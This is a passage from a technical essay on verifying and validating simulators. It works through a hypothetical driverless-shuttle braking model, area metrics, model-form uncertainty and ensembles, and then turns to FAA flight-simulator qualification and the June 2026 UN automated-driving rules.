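At 70 km/h the braking error grows to 3.8 metres but the camera error grows only to 2.7 metres, so the simulator overstates the clearance by 1.1 metres. If the company corrected only the camera delay, agreement at 50 km/h would worsen by 1.9 metres, and an engineer who looked only at whole drives might undo the correct repair. A test of one tyre on a drum would have revealed the friction error.

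In general, the difference between a simulated and a measured result is the sum of errors in the model, in its numerical solution and in the measurement. These errors can cancel, so a difference of zero does not mean each error is zero.

### Measuring agreement with an area

Each comparison in the hierarchy needs a measure of agreement. Oberkampf and Trucano criticise the standard practice in fluid dynamics of plotting simulated and measured curves on one graph and declaring the code validated if they look close. The graph often omits the errors in the simulation and the measurements, and no threshold is set for how close the curves must be. Playing a generated drive beside a real one encourages the same judgement by eye.

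The *area validation metric* puts a number on the disagreement. *Multi-Model Validity Assessment of Groundwater Flow Simulation Models Using Area Metric Approach* (2017), which credits the metric to Ferson and colleagues (2008), uses it to rank rival models of groundwater flow at a landfill. The metric compares two cumulative distributions. For stopping distances, F(x) is the share of stops that are no longer than x metres. It rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. The metric is the area between the simulated curve and the measured one:

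d = ∫ | F_simulated(x) − F_measured(x) | dx

The result has the units of the output, here metres. The table compares four stops on a test track with the results of three imaginary simulators.

| Source | Four stops from 50 km/h (m) | Mean (m) | Area from track data (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test track | 15.2, 15.8, 16.2, 16.8 | 16.0 | – |
| Simulator A | 16.0, 16.0, 16.0, 16.0 | 16.0 | 0.5 |
| Simulator B | 14.3, 14.9, 15.3, 15.9 | 15.1 | 0.9 |
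| Simulator C | 14.8, 15.0, 15.2, 15.4 | 15.1 | 0.9 |

Simulator A always gives 16.0 metres, so its curve jumps from 0 to 1 there, while the measured curve rises by 0.25 at each stop. Between 15.2 and 15.8 metres the curves are 0.25 apart, which contributes 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. From 15.8 to 16.2 metres they are 0.5 apart, which contributes 0.20, and from 16.2 to 16.8 metres they are 0.25 apart, which contributes 0.15. The total area between the curves is 0.5 metres. The means are equal, so comparing them would show no error, but the area reflects the scatter missing from the simulator's results.

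A vague prediction can meet NASA's minimum requirement just by having a wide interval. The metric also keeps vagueness from hiding an error in the mean, because the area between two distributions is never smaller than the difference between their means.

The area metric can miss errors in scatter. Simulators B and C both score 0.9, although B has the right scatter and C has far too little. *On the Failure of the Area Metric for Validation Exercises* shows, using normal distributions, that a fairly small difference between the means is enough to make the metric insensitive to the standard deviation. This matters for the shuttle because C's longest stop is 1.4 metres shorter than the longest real one, while B's is 0.9 metres shorter. An engineer should therefore report the spread and the worst cases beside the area. Even a perfect simulator would rarely score zero against a sample of only four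 stops.

### Verification with and without equations

ASME's committee wants verification to come before validation, because a coding mistake can lead to a false conclusion about the model. Conventional programs have a strong test for such mistakes. When the engineer cut the braking program's time step to a tenth, its error also fell to a tenth, as theory predicts for this simple method. If the error had fallen more slowly, the engineer would have looked for a bug.

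Few realistic problems have an exact answer, so engineers invent one to test the program against. In Schwer's example of a beam bending under a load, the engineer makes up a shape for the bent beam, uses the beam equation to work out which load would produce that shape, and gives the program that load. A correct program returns the made-up shape, with an error that falls at the expected rate as the engineer divides the beam into smaller pieces. In the real calculation the answer is unknown, so the analyst refines the grid and estimates the remaining error from how much the result still changes. Schwer suspects that the lack of such refinement studies is the largest omission in the verification of structural simulations, and finds this distressing because it is easy to remedy. Verification can also follow a hierarchy. The US National Academies note that testing a program's smallest building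 blocks makes the next level easier to test.

*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) makes 16 recommendations for machine learning that predicts physical systems. It also explains why the usual convergence test, which refines a grid and checks how fast the error falls, fails for most neural networks. A network has no grid to refine, and there is no general procedure for deciding how much wider or deeper to make it as the data grow. Theory seldom predicts how fast the error should fall. The error also often levels off because training gets stuck in a local minimum, so a plateau is weaker evidence of a bug than it would be in a conventional program.

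Jakeman and colleagues recommend several tests. Engineers can generate data from a known source, such as a second network with random weights, and check whether training recovers that source. They can repeat training with different data samples and random starting points, and report how much the error varies. They should also add training data and record whether the error falls, even if they have no theoretical rate to compare it with. All of these tests need data that the network has not trained on, and engineers should run them on idealised problems before realistic ones.

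For the shuttle, an engineer could generate 10,000 stops from the braking formula, train a network on most of them, and check its predictions for the rest. This might reveal that someone had confused kilometres per hour with miles per hour, but it would not show that the network is right about real streets, for which nobody has the formula. Repeated training takes little compute for a network with two million parameters and a lot for one with a billion. Jakeman and colleagues accept that a full convergence study may be impractical on realistic problems, and then prioritize measuring the error of the version the team plans to deploy.

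### Four domains for a learned model

Jakeman and colleagues also ask teams to specify four domains, the conditions under which they will verify, calibrate, validate and apply the model. Their example is a model of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. In the *verification* domain, the model has to reproduce simple solutions for the state of the ice. In the *calibration* domain, engineers adjust the unknown friction between ice and land until the model matches the measured speed of the surface. In the *validation* domain, they compare its predictions with how fast the grounding line, where the ice begins to float, moved over the past decade. In the *application* domain, they use the model to predict the change in the glacier's mass by 2100. The processes become more complicated and the supporting data scarcer with each domain, as they do with each tier of the hierarchy.

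Machine-learning engineers may misread the terms "calibration" and "validation". Calibration here comes after training and changes the network's inputs, such as the friction under the ice, but not its weights. In machine learning, validation often means scoring the network on a "validation set", some of the team's own data held back during training. A good score shows only that the network can predict data similar to its training data.

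Another recommendation is to quantify every source of uncertainty in the final prediction. Learned models have two sources that conventional ones may lack, because their training data are finite and training may not find the best weights. A generative model's own uncertainty estimate typically covers only part of the total. The shuttle company, which graded itself 1 for uncertainty in the previous section, could begin to improve by training five copies of its simulator from different starting points and comparing the stopping distances they predict. Even if the distances matched, all five copies could share the same error.

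### One network with no separate parts

The company's simulator is a single video network, with no separate tyre model that could be checked against drum tests. Whatever the network has learned about grip is spread through the same weights as what it has learned about rain, shop fronts and pedestrians, so retraining it to correct one of these can disturb the others.

The company can still imitate a low-tier test. It could give the network images of an empty, dry street at 50 km/h, command full braking, generate 200 clips, estimate the stopping distance in each, and compute the area between the distribution of those distances and that of the track data. Estimating distances from images would add some error. If the area were only 0.2 metres for a conventional simulator, the result would support predictions about other scenes, because the program uses the same friction equation when a child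 runs out. The video network also uses the same weights in both scenes, but what they compute depends on the whole image, so adding a child may change how the simulated shuttle slows. If the vehicle stopped in time in nearly every recorded emergency, the network could have learned to show that outcome whenever it generates an emergency.

Setting the conditions of a test is also harder. In the braking program, an engineer types μ = 0.1 for ice. The video network has no such input, so the engineer has to show it a street that looks icy. For the same reason, the company can't calibrate the network as Jakeman and colleagues describe, and can only train it further. Training on recordings of whole drives rewards the network for producing the right images, whether they result from correct physics or from errors that cancel. The company can still compare whole simulated drives with real ones, but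 it then relies on the top tier, where data are scarcest and cancelling errors are hardest to detect.

### Probes, modules and built-in physics

Developers have three main ways to recover some of what the lower tiers provided. One is to test a network on single physical behaviours. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 describes such a test, from Einsia AI, in *Einsia AI发布世界模型终极大考！直面「物理规律理解」，最高仅57分* (2026). The test includes a ball falling through the air, a beam of light striking a mirror, and a melting block of ice with a stone inside. The highest score was 57 points, although current models can generate sharp images and smooth motion. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) gives the example of a video model that produces gorgeous but physically impossible flames.

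Probes give developers a known answer to test against, as unit problems do. They are more informative when a network fails than when it passes. If a network draws a falling ball wrongly, its developers have a defect to investigate, but drawing the ball correctly shows nothing about tyres on wet asphalt. Even a perfect score on tyres would not show how the network handles a tyre, a camera and a pedestrian in the same scene. If developers train the network on the probes, the probes become calibration data. Scores for general video models are a poor guide to one company's driving simulator, so the company would need to run its own probes, chosen from the rows of its validation hierarchy.

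Another option is a modular simulator in which only some parts are learned. The company could keep equations for the tyres, brakes and vehicle, and train separate networks for the camera images and the pedestrians. This restores most of the hierarchy. The parts exchange quantities with units, such as a speed or a braking force, so an engineer can test each part against its own measurements, find which one caused an error, and replace it without retraining the rest. Jakeman and colleagues report progress in estimating the extrapolation error of hybrid models in which reliable physical equations surround the less reliable part. For purely learned models, they think estimating the error due to the model's structure still needs significant research.

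Validating each module of a simulator separately does not validate the interactions between them. During a simulated drive, the pedestrian network reacts to a shuttle whose movements come from another module, and these movements may differ from anything in the network's training data. Dividing a simulator into modules can also leave out effects that involve more than one of them. On a wet road, for example, a passing lorry throws spray onto the shuttle's camera, but neither the tyre module nor the camera module will include this effect unless someone adds it. A video network trained on rainy drives may well reproduce the spray without anyone specifying it. Modules therefore make a simulator easier to check, but they don't always make it more accurate.

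Developers can also build physical laws into the network. Ghosh (2026), in *Reduced-Order Models*, distinguishes several ways to do this, including deriving the network's internal representation from the governing equations, penalizing violations of those equations during training, and combining equations and learned parts in one model. The choice affects how strong the evidence is. A penalty discourages violations in the training examples but doesn't prevent them elsewhere, whereas a model that can only represent energy-conserving motion will conserve energy in every scene.

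Ghosh's main example comes from the early 2010s, when engineers controlled the cooling of a research data centre with a simplified model of its air temperatures, built from about a hundred measurement points. The model predicted how temperatures would respond to new air conditioner settings, and its error had a mathematical limit, so the controller could determine when a prediction was reliable. Ghosh argues that learned world models lack such limits, and that this keeps them out of critical systems more than inaccuracy does. But he concedes that the older methods achieved their limits under narrow conditions. They used linear representations, needed fresh calibration for each building, and could certify predictions only seconds ahead. Networks that generate scenes such as a busy street are far from meeting those conditions.

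Physical laws built into a simulator rule out certain errors, such as a shuttle that gains speed while braking on a level road, but many wrong predictions are consistent with those laws. Conservation laws do not determine whether a pedestrian will wait, for example. The simulator with a friction coefficient of 0.95 conserves energy but still stops the shuttle 1.9 metres too soon.

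## Uncertainty about the form of the model

A simulation can have no bugs and use carefully measured inputs, yet still be wrong because its equations leave something out. Engineers call doubt about a model's structure *model-form uncertainty*. It is hard to estimate because rerunning the model with finer steps or different inputs does not reveal what the model omits.

### A braking formula on a wet road

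The shuttle's braking formula, d = v·t + v²/(2μg), assumes that friction stays constant until the shuttle stops. On a wet road, friction is lower at higher speeds because the tyre has less time to push the water aside. Suppose the friction coefficient on a wet track falls linearly with speed, from 0.70 near standstill to 0.35 at 70 km/h. With the usual brake delay of 0.2 seconds, the real shuttle then stops in 7.6 metres from 30 km/h, 21.4 metres from 50 km/h and 46.4 metres from 70 km/h.

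An engineer who tries to predict these distances faces several kinds of error. *Numerical error* comes from the calculation, and smaller time steps reduce it. *Parameter uncertainty* comes from not knowing the right value of μ for this surface, and measuring the friction reduces it. Neither remedy corrects the error caused by leaving water out of the formula. That requires a new term, because no parameter values make the formula fit at all three speeds. If the engineer sets μ to 0.528, the predicted distance is right at 50 km/h, 0.8 metres too long at 30 km/h and 6 metres too short at 70 km/h. If the engineer also adjusts the brake delay to fit both 30 and 50 km/h, the brakes have to act slightly before the command, and the distance is still about 4 metres too short at 70 km/h.

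NASA's handbook turns this into a diagnostic rule. If engineers have verified a model and still can't tune it to match the referent, they should suspect its form. The rule works here only because the tests covered three speeds, since engineers can tune the model to match the results at any one speed.

### An interval for the model's error

Where engineers do have a measurement, they can put limits on the model's error. The usual method comes from ASME's *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), known as V&V 20. Freitas (2010), in *Effective Use of V&V20 Solution Verification Methodology*, explains the reasoning as vice-chair of the committee that wrote it. The engineer subtracts the measured value D from the simulated value S to get the comparison error, E = S − D. Both values differ from the unknown true value, so

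E = model error + numerical error + input error − measurement error

The engineer knows E but none of the terms on the right. For the last three, however, it is possible to estimate a standard uncertainty, meaning the typical size of the error. V&V 20 combines these into a validation uncertainty:

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²)

The model error then lies within E ± k·u_val. If the errors follow a normal distribution, k = 2 gives about 95% confidence. Without an assumption about their distribution, the interval has no definite confidence level.

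Suppose the simulator predicts that the shuttle will stop in 42 metres from 80 km/h on a damp track, and the measured distance is 40 metres. The standard uncertainties are 0.3 metres for the numerical solution, 0.8 metres for the inputs and 0.5 metres for the measurement. Then E is 2 metres and u_val is √(0.09 + 0.64 + 0.25), or about 1 metre. With k = 2, the model error lies between about 0 and 4 metres. The simulator probably overstates the stopping distance, which is safer than understating it, but the test can't show whether it does so by a few centimetres or by about 4 metres.

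The calculation also helps engineers decide whether to spend money on better measurements or a better model. An input uncertainty of 0.8 metres corresponds to knowing μ only to within about 0.014. Halving that uncertainty with a better friction measurement would shrink the interval to between 0.6 and 3.4 metres. Engineers know the model error fairly well, and can look for its cause, when E is much larger than u_val. If E is smaller than u_val, they can't distinguish the model error from the uncertainty in the comparison, and refining the equations is pointless until the measurements improve.

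A team can also narrow the interval without learning anything new. Freitas distinguishes a general model from the same model with one particular set of inputs. If the team declares μ = 0.67 to be part of the model, u_input disappears from the formula and the interval becomes 0.8 to 3.2 metres, but the model error now includes any error in μ. A learned simulator's model error always includes errors in its weights, since the weights are fixed after training and nobody has a separate uncertainty for each one. A reader of a V&V 20 result therefore needs to know which errors the team counted as the model's.

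ASME's worked example changes the form of its model, much as adding a term for water changes the braking formula. It compares simulated and measured heat transfer in a tube with metal fins, then repeats the comparison with a model that also includes the conductance of the joint between fin and tube.

The method's scope is limited to measuring accuracy for a specified variable at a specified validation point, in a simulation of the actual experiment's conditions (Hills, 2010, *Overview of ASME V&V 20-2009 standard for verification and validation*). An interval of 0 to 4 metres at 80 km/h on a damp track does not apply at 100 km/h, or on ice. Sandia National Laboratories adds that the method mainly suits systems that give one repeatable number, while V&V 10 compares whole distributions with the area metric.

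### A correction learned from data

To predict between the test points, engineers need an estimate of the model's error as a function of the conditions. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed the approach that most later work builds on. They observed that analysts typically tuned a model by ad hoc fitting and then used it to predict with the fitted values. They wanted predictions to allow for the remaining uncertainty in those values, and to correct for errors that persist even at the best fit. One of their examples uses data from a release of radiation at Tomsk. In simplified form, their model is

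observation = simulator(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

Here x stands for the conditions, such as speed, and θ for the unknown parameters, such as friction. The discrepancy δ(x) is the difference between reality and the simulator at the best values of θ. Kennedy and O'Hagan model δ as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves. It gives similar corrections at similar speeds, so data at one speed inform the correction at nearby speeds. Far from any data, the expected correction returns to zero and the uncertainty grows.

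*Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) explains that without δ, calibration forces the parameters to fit the data even when the model's structure is wrong, which often biases their estimates. Including δ creates a different problem, which the table illustrates by splitting the three wet stops between formula and correction in two ways.

| Speed (km/h) | Measured stop (m) | Formula, μ = 0.528 (m) | δ needed (m) | Formula, μ = 0.70 (m) | δ needed (m) |
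|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.6 | 8.4 | −0.8 | 6.7 | +0.9 |
| 50 | 21.4 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 16.8 | +4.6 |
| 70 | 46.4 | 40.4 | +6.0 | 31.4 | +15.0 |

Both versions match every measurement exactly, and so would a version built on any other value of μ. Statisticians call θ and δ *confounded* because the data determine their combined effect but not how much each contributes. That division depends on the prior, the analyst's assumptions before seeing the data. A prior that gives more weight to small corrections favours 0.528, although the tyres' true grip at low speed is 0.70. More stops at the same speeds won't separate the two effects. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) warns that the prior on δ can keep affecting the parameter estimates however much data the analyst collects.

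### The simple machine

In *Learning about physical parameters* (2014), Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan studied this problem with an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. Their simulator is a straight line, work = βx, where β is the machine's efficiency and has a true value of 0.65. The machine loses some work to friction, so its actual output, 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x), falls further below the line as effort increases.

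*UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models* (O'Hagan, 2016) shows that an analyst who ignores the discrepancy becomes more confident of a wrong answer as the sample grows. With 11 measurements at efforts between 0.1 and 4, the estimate of β is 0.562, with a standard deviation of 0.029. With 91 measurements, it is 0.571, with a standard deviation of 0.012, which puts the true value more than six standard deviations away. The answer also depends on where the measurements lie. Unlimited data from the same range would give 0.565 with no uncertainty, while unlimited data from efforts between 2 and 6 would give 0.529, also with no uncertainty.

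Adding a Gaussian process for δ removes the false confidence. The range of plausible values for β becomes much wider and no longer shrinks around the wrong number, though in this example it still misses 0.65. Predictions at an effort of 1.5, within the range of the data, are correct and improve with more measurements. At an effort of 6, beyond data that stop at 4, more measurements don't help. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan recovered the true efficiency only when they gave the analysis realistic information about δ, specifying that the loss is zero at zero effort and grows with effort, as anyone who understands friction would expect.

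*Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (Tuo and Wu, 2017) notes that the method predicts physical responses more reliably than it recovers parameters, and proves that its predictions are consistent under certain mathematical conditions. An engineer can therefore use the calibrated model to predict stopping distances between 30 and 70 km/h even if its μ is meaningless, but needs a meaningful μ to reuse it for a heavier shuttle or to predict a stop from 100 km/h.

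At 100 km/h, the correction learned at lower speeds gives little guidance. If the grip kept falling at the same rate, the real shuttle would need about 124 metres to stop. The formula with μ = 0.528 gives 80 metres, and so does the corrected prediction once the learned correction has faded to zero. Its uncertainty interval would be wide, but O'Hagan cautions that such intervals may still not be wide enough. The correction describes the size of the formula's errors at certain speeds but not their cause, which we would need to know to justify applying it at other speeds.

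Engineers can reduce the confounding by taking other kinds of measurements. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error* recommends measuring several outputs or testing under several operating conditions. For the shuttle, that might mean recording deceleration throughout each stop as well as the final distance, which would show directly that grip changes with speed. A drum test from the bottom of the validation hierarchy also helps because it measures friction separately, so engineers rely less on the whole-vehicle data to separate μ from δ.

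### Probability boxes and safety factors

Someone still has to decide whether the shuttle may drive down a wet street where nobody has measured the friction. Suppose the effective value of μ there is between 0.45 and 0.60, and stopping distances from 50 km/h also vary from stop to stop with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The shuttle brakes 25 metres before the start of a crossing.

Roy, Oberkampf and Patil (2016) used *probability boxes* to treat such mixed uncertainty in a challenge problem from Sandia. They describe inherent variation with probability distributions and most uncertainty from lack of knowledge with intervals. In a typical calculation, an outer loop picks a value of μ from its interval, and an inner loop simulates many stops with that value to produce a cumulative distribution of stopping distances. Repeating this for many values of μ gives a family of curves whose outer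 edges form the box.

For the wet street, the average stopping distance is 19.2 metres at one end of the interval and 24.6 metres at the other, so the chance of overrunning the crossing is between almost zero and 35%. An analyst who treated every value of μ in the interval as equally likely would report a single figure of about 4%. No data support that assumption, and the single figure hides the possibility that about a third of stops on this street would end on the crossing.

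Engineers can include model-form uncertainty by moving both edges of the box outwards by the model's error in validation. Using the 0.9 metres from the area metric in the previous section raises the upper limit from 35% to 70%. But the validation tests were done on a dry track, so even the wider box is only reliable if the error is no larger in the wet. If a manager finds a range of 0% to 70% too wide to be useful, engineers can narrow it by measuring the street.

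NASA's cruder method is the *model uncertainty factor*, a number by which engineers multiply a predicted load. NASA-STD-5002B, the agency's standard for the loads that spacecraft must survive (NASA, 2026), gives a factor of 1.4 to 1.5 for preliminary design, when the model has not been tested against hardware. The factor falls to 1.2 to 1.25 for the final design, and to 1.1 after vibration tests have validated the model. To be validated, the model must, among other things, match the important natural frequencies to within 5%. Earlier NASA guidance let the factor fall to 1.0. The agency now says that most test programmes don't support this, since it would imply that the model captured all the dynamics. It also says that the factor can never replace verifying the model.

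A factor is easy to apply and remember, but it assumes that errors stay in proportion to the prediction. For the wet stops, a factor of 1.2 would cover the tuned formula's error at 70 km/h, but even 1.5 would be too small at 100 km/h. NASA's values also reflect general practice with one family of structural models, and developers of learned simulators have no comparable record. Some errors in learned simulators, such as leaving a cyclist out of the scene, can't be covered by a factor because they have no size to multiply.

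### What takes the place of δ in a learned simulator

In Kennedy and O'Hagan's equation, a physical formula makes the main prediction and δ corrects it. A learned simulator combines the prediction and the correction. A network trained on wet stops at many speeds can reproduce the fall in grip without a term for water, because it can fit almost any curve the data follow. O'Hagan would call the network's weights tuning parameters. They have no true values to recover, so the confounding of θ and δ does little harm within the range of the data.

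Outside that range, the network is less trustworthy than the corrected formula, which still relies on physics and has an uncertainty interval that widens. The network has no underlying formula, and its video of a stop from 100 km/h may look as sharp as its video of a stop from 50 km/h.

A network also has a form, set by its inputs and how much history it keeps, and training can't correct errors in that form. Suppose a camera can't distinguish a wet road from one covered in clear ice, and one in ten of the wet-looking roads in the recordings was icy. A well-trained network will generate a long skid in about a tenth of its clips of such roads. That rate is right for the town as a whole, but on a given night a particular street is either icy or not, and a road sensor could detect which. In the network's output, this lack of knowledge looks like inherent variation, and more recordings from the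 same camera won't separate the two.

Developers can estimate the discrepancy without examining the simulator's internals, by comparing its outputs with reality across many scenarios. Lin, Wang and Iyengar (2025) give a method for this in *Model-Free Assessment of Simulator Fidelity via Quantile Curves*. For each scenario, they use real observations to find a range of plausible values for the real quantity, such as the average stopping distance. They record the largest gap between that range and the simulator's output, then sort the gaps from all scenarios into a curve. The shuttle company might learn from such a curve that the error stays below 1.5 metres in 90% of scenarios. Lin and colleagues demonstrated the method by comparing the survey answers of four large language models with those of real people, so they have not shown how well it works on driving video.

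The curve comes with a mathematical guarantee for new scenarios, but the guarantee is weak for small test programmes. For 200 scenarios, 95% confidence and an average confidence level of 0.9 for the ranges, the paper's formula gives an allowance for limited data of about 0.46, so a limit meant to cover 95% of new scenarios is guaranteed to cover only about half of them. With 10,000 scenarios, the guaranteed share rises to about 88%. Actual coverage may well be better, because the guarantee allows for the worst case. The guarantee also requires new scenarios to come from the same population as the tested ones, and the method generally needs more than one real observation of each scenario. The company could repeat a braking test many times, but it can't repeat a recorded encounter with a particular pedestrian. Unlike δ(x), the curve doesn't show the direction of the error, so the company can't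 use it to correct a prediction.

### When copies of a network agree

Developers often estimate a network's uncertainty with an *ensemble*, such as the five retrained copies from the previous section. The members learn nearly the same response where data are plentiful, but their predictions tend to spread apart where there are too few data to constrain them. Some training methods use this disagreement to penalise a policy for entering states that the data cover poorly.

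If each member predicts a mean and a variance, as the Robotic World Model does for each number in its next observation, the total variance has two parts:

total variance = average of the members' variances + variance of the members' means

The first part represents the scatter that the members predict from one stop to the next. The second represents the disagreement among their predictions, which developers usually interpret as epistemic uncertainty.

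Suppose the shuttle company trains its five networks only on recordings of dry streets, then uses each to predict the average stopping distance from 50 km/h on a wet street. They predict 15.8, 15.9, 16.0, 16.1 and 16.2 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.6 metres between stops. The disagreement between the networks adds almost nothing to that spread, so the combined prediction is 16.0 metres with a standard deviation of 0.62. The real average is 21.4 metres, almost nine standard deviations above the prediction.

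A simple equation shows why the ensemble gave no warning. The prediction of each member is

prediction = truth + shared error + individual error

The truth and the shared error are the same for every member, so they cancel when one prediction is subtracted from another. Disagreement between members therefore measures only their individual errors. Averaging the five predictions tends to reduce the individual errors but does not change the shared error of 5.4 metres.

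Members of an ensemble can share an error for several reasons. The training data for all five networks lacked stops on wet roads. Networks with the same design also lack the same inputs, so if one has no input that indicates ice, none of them can account for it. If their shared training objective rewards overall similarity between images, it barely penalizes errors in a distant pedestrian, who covers few pixels. Training a large video model from scratch is expensive, so a company is likely to start all five copies from the same supplier's weights, which gives them the same initial errors.

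Strong disagreement between the members of an ensemble is useful evidence of error, because at most one of several conflicting answers can be right. Agreement is much weaker evidence of accuracy, though it is more valuable when the members have less in common, for example if one comes from another supplier, one learned from another town's recordings and one is a conventional physics simulator. Even then, developers have to compare the ensemble's disagreement with its measured errors before they can treat that disagreement as an estimate of error in metres.

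### Many futures from one model

A video model can produce a different future each time it runs from the same starting image, and it is easy to mistake this variety for a measure of uncertainty. Suppose the company generates 200 clips of a pedestrian waiting at a kerb as the shuttle approaches, and the pedestrian steps out in 20 of them. The pedestrian's probability of stepping out in the model is then about 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 7% to 15%. With 20,000 clips and the same proportion, the interval narrows to 9.6% to 10.4%.

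The narrower interval describes the probability in the model, not on the real street. If the training videos came mostly from places where drivers rarely give way, the pedestrians in them may have learned to wait. In a town where people expect drivers to let them cross, the real figure might be 30%, and generating more clips would not reveal it. Like the analyst of the simple machine, the company would only become surer of the wrong value. The variety among the clips is also partly a design choice. Many generators have a setting that controls how diverse their samples are, and changing it adds no knowledge about pedestrians.

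To represent both kinds of uncertainty, the company could nest them as in a probability box, generating many futures from each of several simulators and reporting the range of their estimates. If three simulators gave 7%, 10% and 14%, the company would report 7% to 14%. That range reflects more of the uncertainty than 10% alone, but it still excludes the true value of 30%. An ensemble covers only the simulators that someone has trained, whereas a probability box covers every value in the interval that the engineer chose for μ.

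One observer counting pedestrians at the crossing could find the error in an afternoon. If 30 of 100 pedestrians stepped out in front of an approaching shuttle, the 95% interval for the real proportion would run from about 22% to 40%, well outside the simulators' range. The company would then have measured the discrepancy for that crossing at that time of day, but would still need a reason to apply it to another crossing.

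## What regulators require of simulators for pilots and driverless cars

The shuttle company in the earlier examples chose its own limits on acceptable error, but a government sets the limits for simulators that train airline pilots. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks each flight simulator against measurements of the real aircraft before an airline may count hours in it towards a pilot's training. This is the oldest formal system for approving simulators that train a safety-critical agent, although the agent is a person. The first worldwide rules for driverless cars, which date only from June 2026, treat simulators differently.

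### How the FAA qualifies a flight simulator

The FAA issued its requirements in 2006 as Part 60 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Part 60 sorts full flight simulators for aeroplanes into four levels, A to D. Levels A and B require a platform that moves in at least three ways, such as pitching, rolling and heaving. Levels C and D require all six kinds of motion, and Level D adds realistic sounds and vibrations. Airlines get more training credit for using a higher-level simulator. A pilot who changes to a new type of airliner can do nearly all the training in a Level D simulator, so the pilot's first flight in the real aircraft may carry passengers, with an instructor in the other seat.

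To qualify a simulator, its operator runs a long list of *objective tests*. In a typical test, the operator sets the simulator to the weight, speed and weather of a real test flight, feeds in the test pilot's control movements, and compares the response with the flight recording. The testing is mostly open-loop, since the actions come from a recording. The FAA fixes the tolerance for each test in advance. In a normal climb, for example, the airspeed must match within 3 knots and the rate of climb within 5% or 100 feet per minute. When the aircraft brakes to a stop on a dry runway, the stopping time must match within 5%. The stopping distance must match within 10% or 200 feet, whichever is smaller, for stops of up to 4,000 feet, and within 5% for longer ones.

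Under a 10% limit, the driverless shuttle's dry-road simulator would pass with an error of 6%, since it predicts a stop of 15.1 metres and the measured stop is 16.0. The braking formula that an engineer tuned to a wet track at 50 km/h would pass with no error at that speed but fail at 70 km/h, where its prediction is 13% too short. The test conditions therefore matter as much as the tolerance, and the FAA specifies both.

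The aircraft's manufacturer supplies the flight recordings. Where none exist, the FAA can accept a comparison with the manufacturer's engineering simulation instead. The tolerances are then much tighter, because two programs that use the same equations should agree almost exactly.

Pilots who are qualified on the aircraft then fly the simulator. In these *subjective tests* they work through a list of tasks, such as an engine failure on take-off, and judge the handling, the view and the sounds. These tests are closed-loop, so they can reveal problems that a replayed recording can't, such as a delay that makes a pilot overcorrect. If the simulator passes, the FAA issues a statement of qualification that lists the training tasks it covers. In military simulation terms, this is an accreditation for stated uses.

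To keep a simulator qualified, the operator must repeat all the objective tests every year, spread over at least four sessions, and check the simulator's basic functions within the 24 hours before any training. The operator must normally repair broken components within 30 days. FAA inspectors return periodically to run their own tests, and the operator must notify the agency before changing software that affects how the simulated aircraft flies.

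### Flight 587

On 12 November 2001, American Airlines flight 587 took off from New York behind a Boeing 747 and flew through its wake. The first officer responded by pushing the rudder pedals fully or almost fully one way and then the other, several times within a few seconds. The loads on the Airbus A300's tail fin reached about twice the certified limit, and the fin broke off. All 260 people on board and five on the ground died.

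In its 2004 report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the accident to the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs". It listed the design of the A300-600's rudder system and elements of the airline's course on recovering from unusual attitudes as contributing factors. One of those elements was a simulator exercise in which the simulated aircraft met the wake of a large jet and rolled sharply. The software briefly weakened the aircraft's response to the pilot's controls so that it would reach a steep bank before the pilot could stop the roll.

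The NTSB concluded that the simulator exercise could have given the first officer an exaggerated idea of what wake turbulence does, led him to associate it with aggressive recovery, and taught him control movements that would produce a very different response in flight. A captain who had flown with him in 1997 recalled him using the rudder aggressively in a wake and saying the course had taught him to.

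The case shows that a simulator can qualify by passing tests of how it reproduces normal flight and still be used for an exercise that teaches something false. The misleading response was deliberate, because the exercise's designers wanted every pilot to practise recovering from a steep bank. The NTSB did not find that a faulty aerodynamic model caused the crash. It said only that the exercise "could have" misled the pilot, and it cited the rudder's design as well as the training.

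Developers of learned simulators face the same risk when they write dangerous scenes by hand. The shuttle company could validate its simulator on ordinary streets, then add a scene in which a child always runs out at a fixed distance. A policy trained on that scene might learn to brake hard whenever it sees a parked van.

### Training beyond the tested range

Another accident led the FAA to extend its tests of simulators. In February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop stalled near Buffalo, New York, and the captain pulled back on the controls when he should have pushed forward. Fifty people died. Until then, airlines had trained pilots mainly to recover at the first warning of a stall. After Congress called for training in full stalls, the FAA had to decide how far to trust simulators in conditions so dangerous that test pilots rarely enter them.

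The FAA's March 2016 rule on "extended envelope" training requires the simulator's model of the aircraft to extend at least 10 degrees beyond the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) at which the wing stalls. Where there are no flight-test data, the developer can use wind-tunnel measurements and analysis, but must state where the data came from and the range over which the model is valid. A pilot who knows how the aircraft stalls then has to judge whether the simulator is realistic enough for the training. The FAA also applied these requirements to existing simulators that airlines wanted to use for this training.

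The rule also requires a display that shows instructors whether the simulated aircraft is inside its *validation envelope*. The envelope has three regions: one supported by flight tests, one supported by wind-tunnel data or analysis, and one where the model extrapolates. The display shows NASA's domain of validation live during training. If a pilot recovers successfully in the extrapolated region, the instructor can see this and discount the recovery. The display works because two numbers, the angle of attack and the angle of sideslip, describe much of what matters to the airflow, whereas camera images can't be summarized this way.

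The FAA's standards also address the kind of programming that the NTSB had criticised. Weakening the controls to force an upset is generally unacceptable, unless the instructor does so only to reposition the aircraft while the pilot is not flying.

### The UN rules of June 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) is the United Nations body in which governments agree on technical rules for vehicles. On 24 June 2026 it adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. Their technical requirements are closely aligned, but two sets are needed because countries regulate cars differently. In the EU, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it, while in the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the government can act afterwards.

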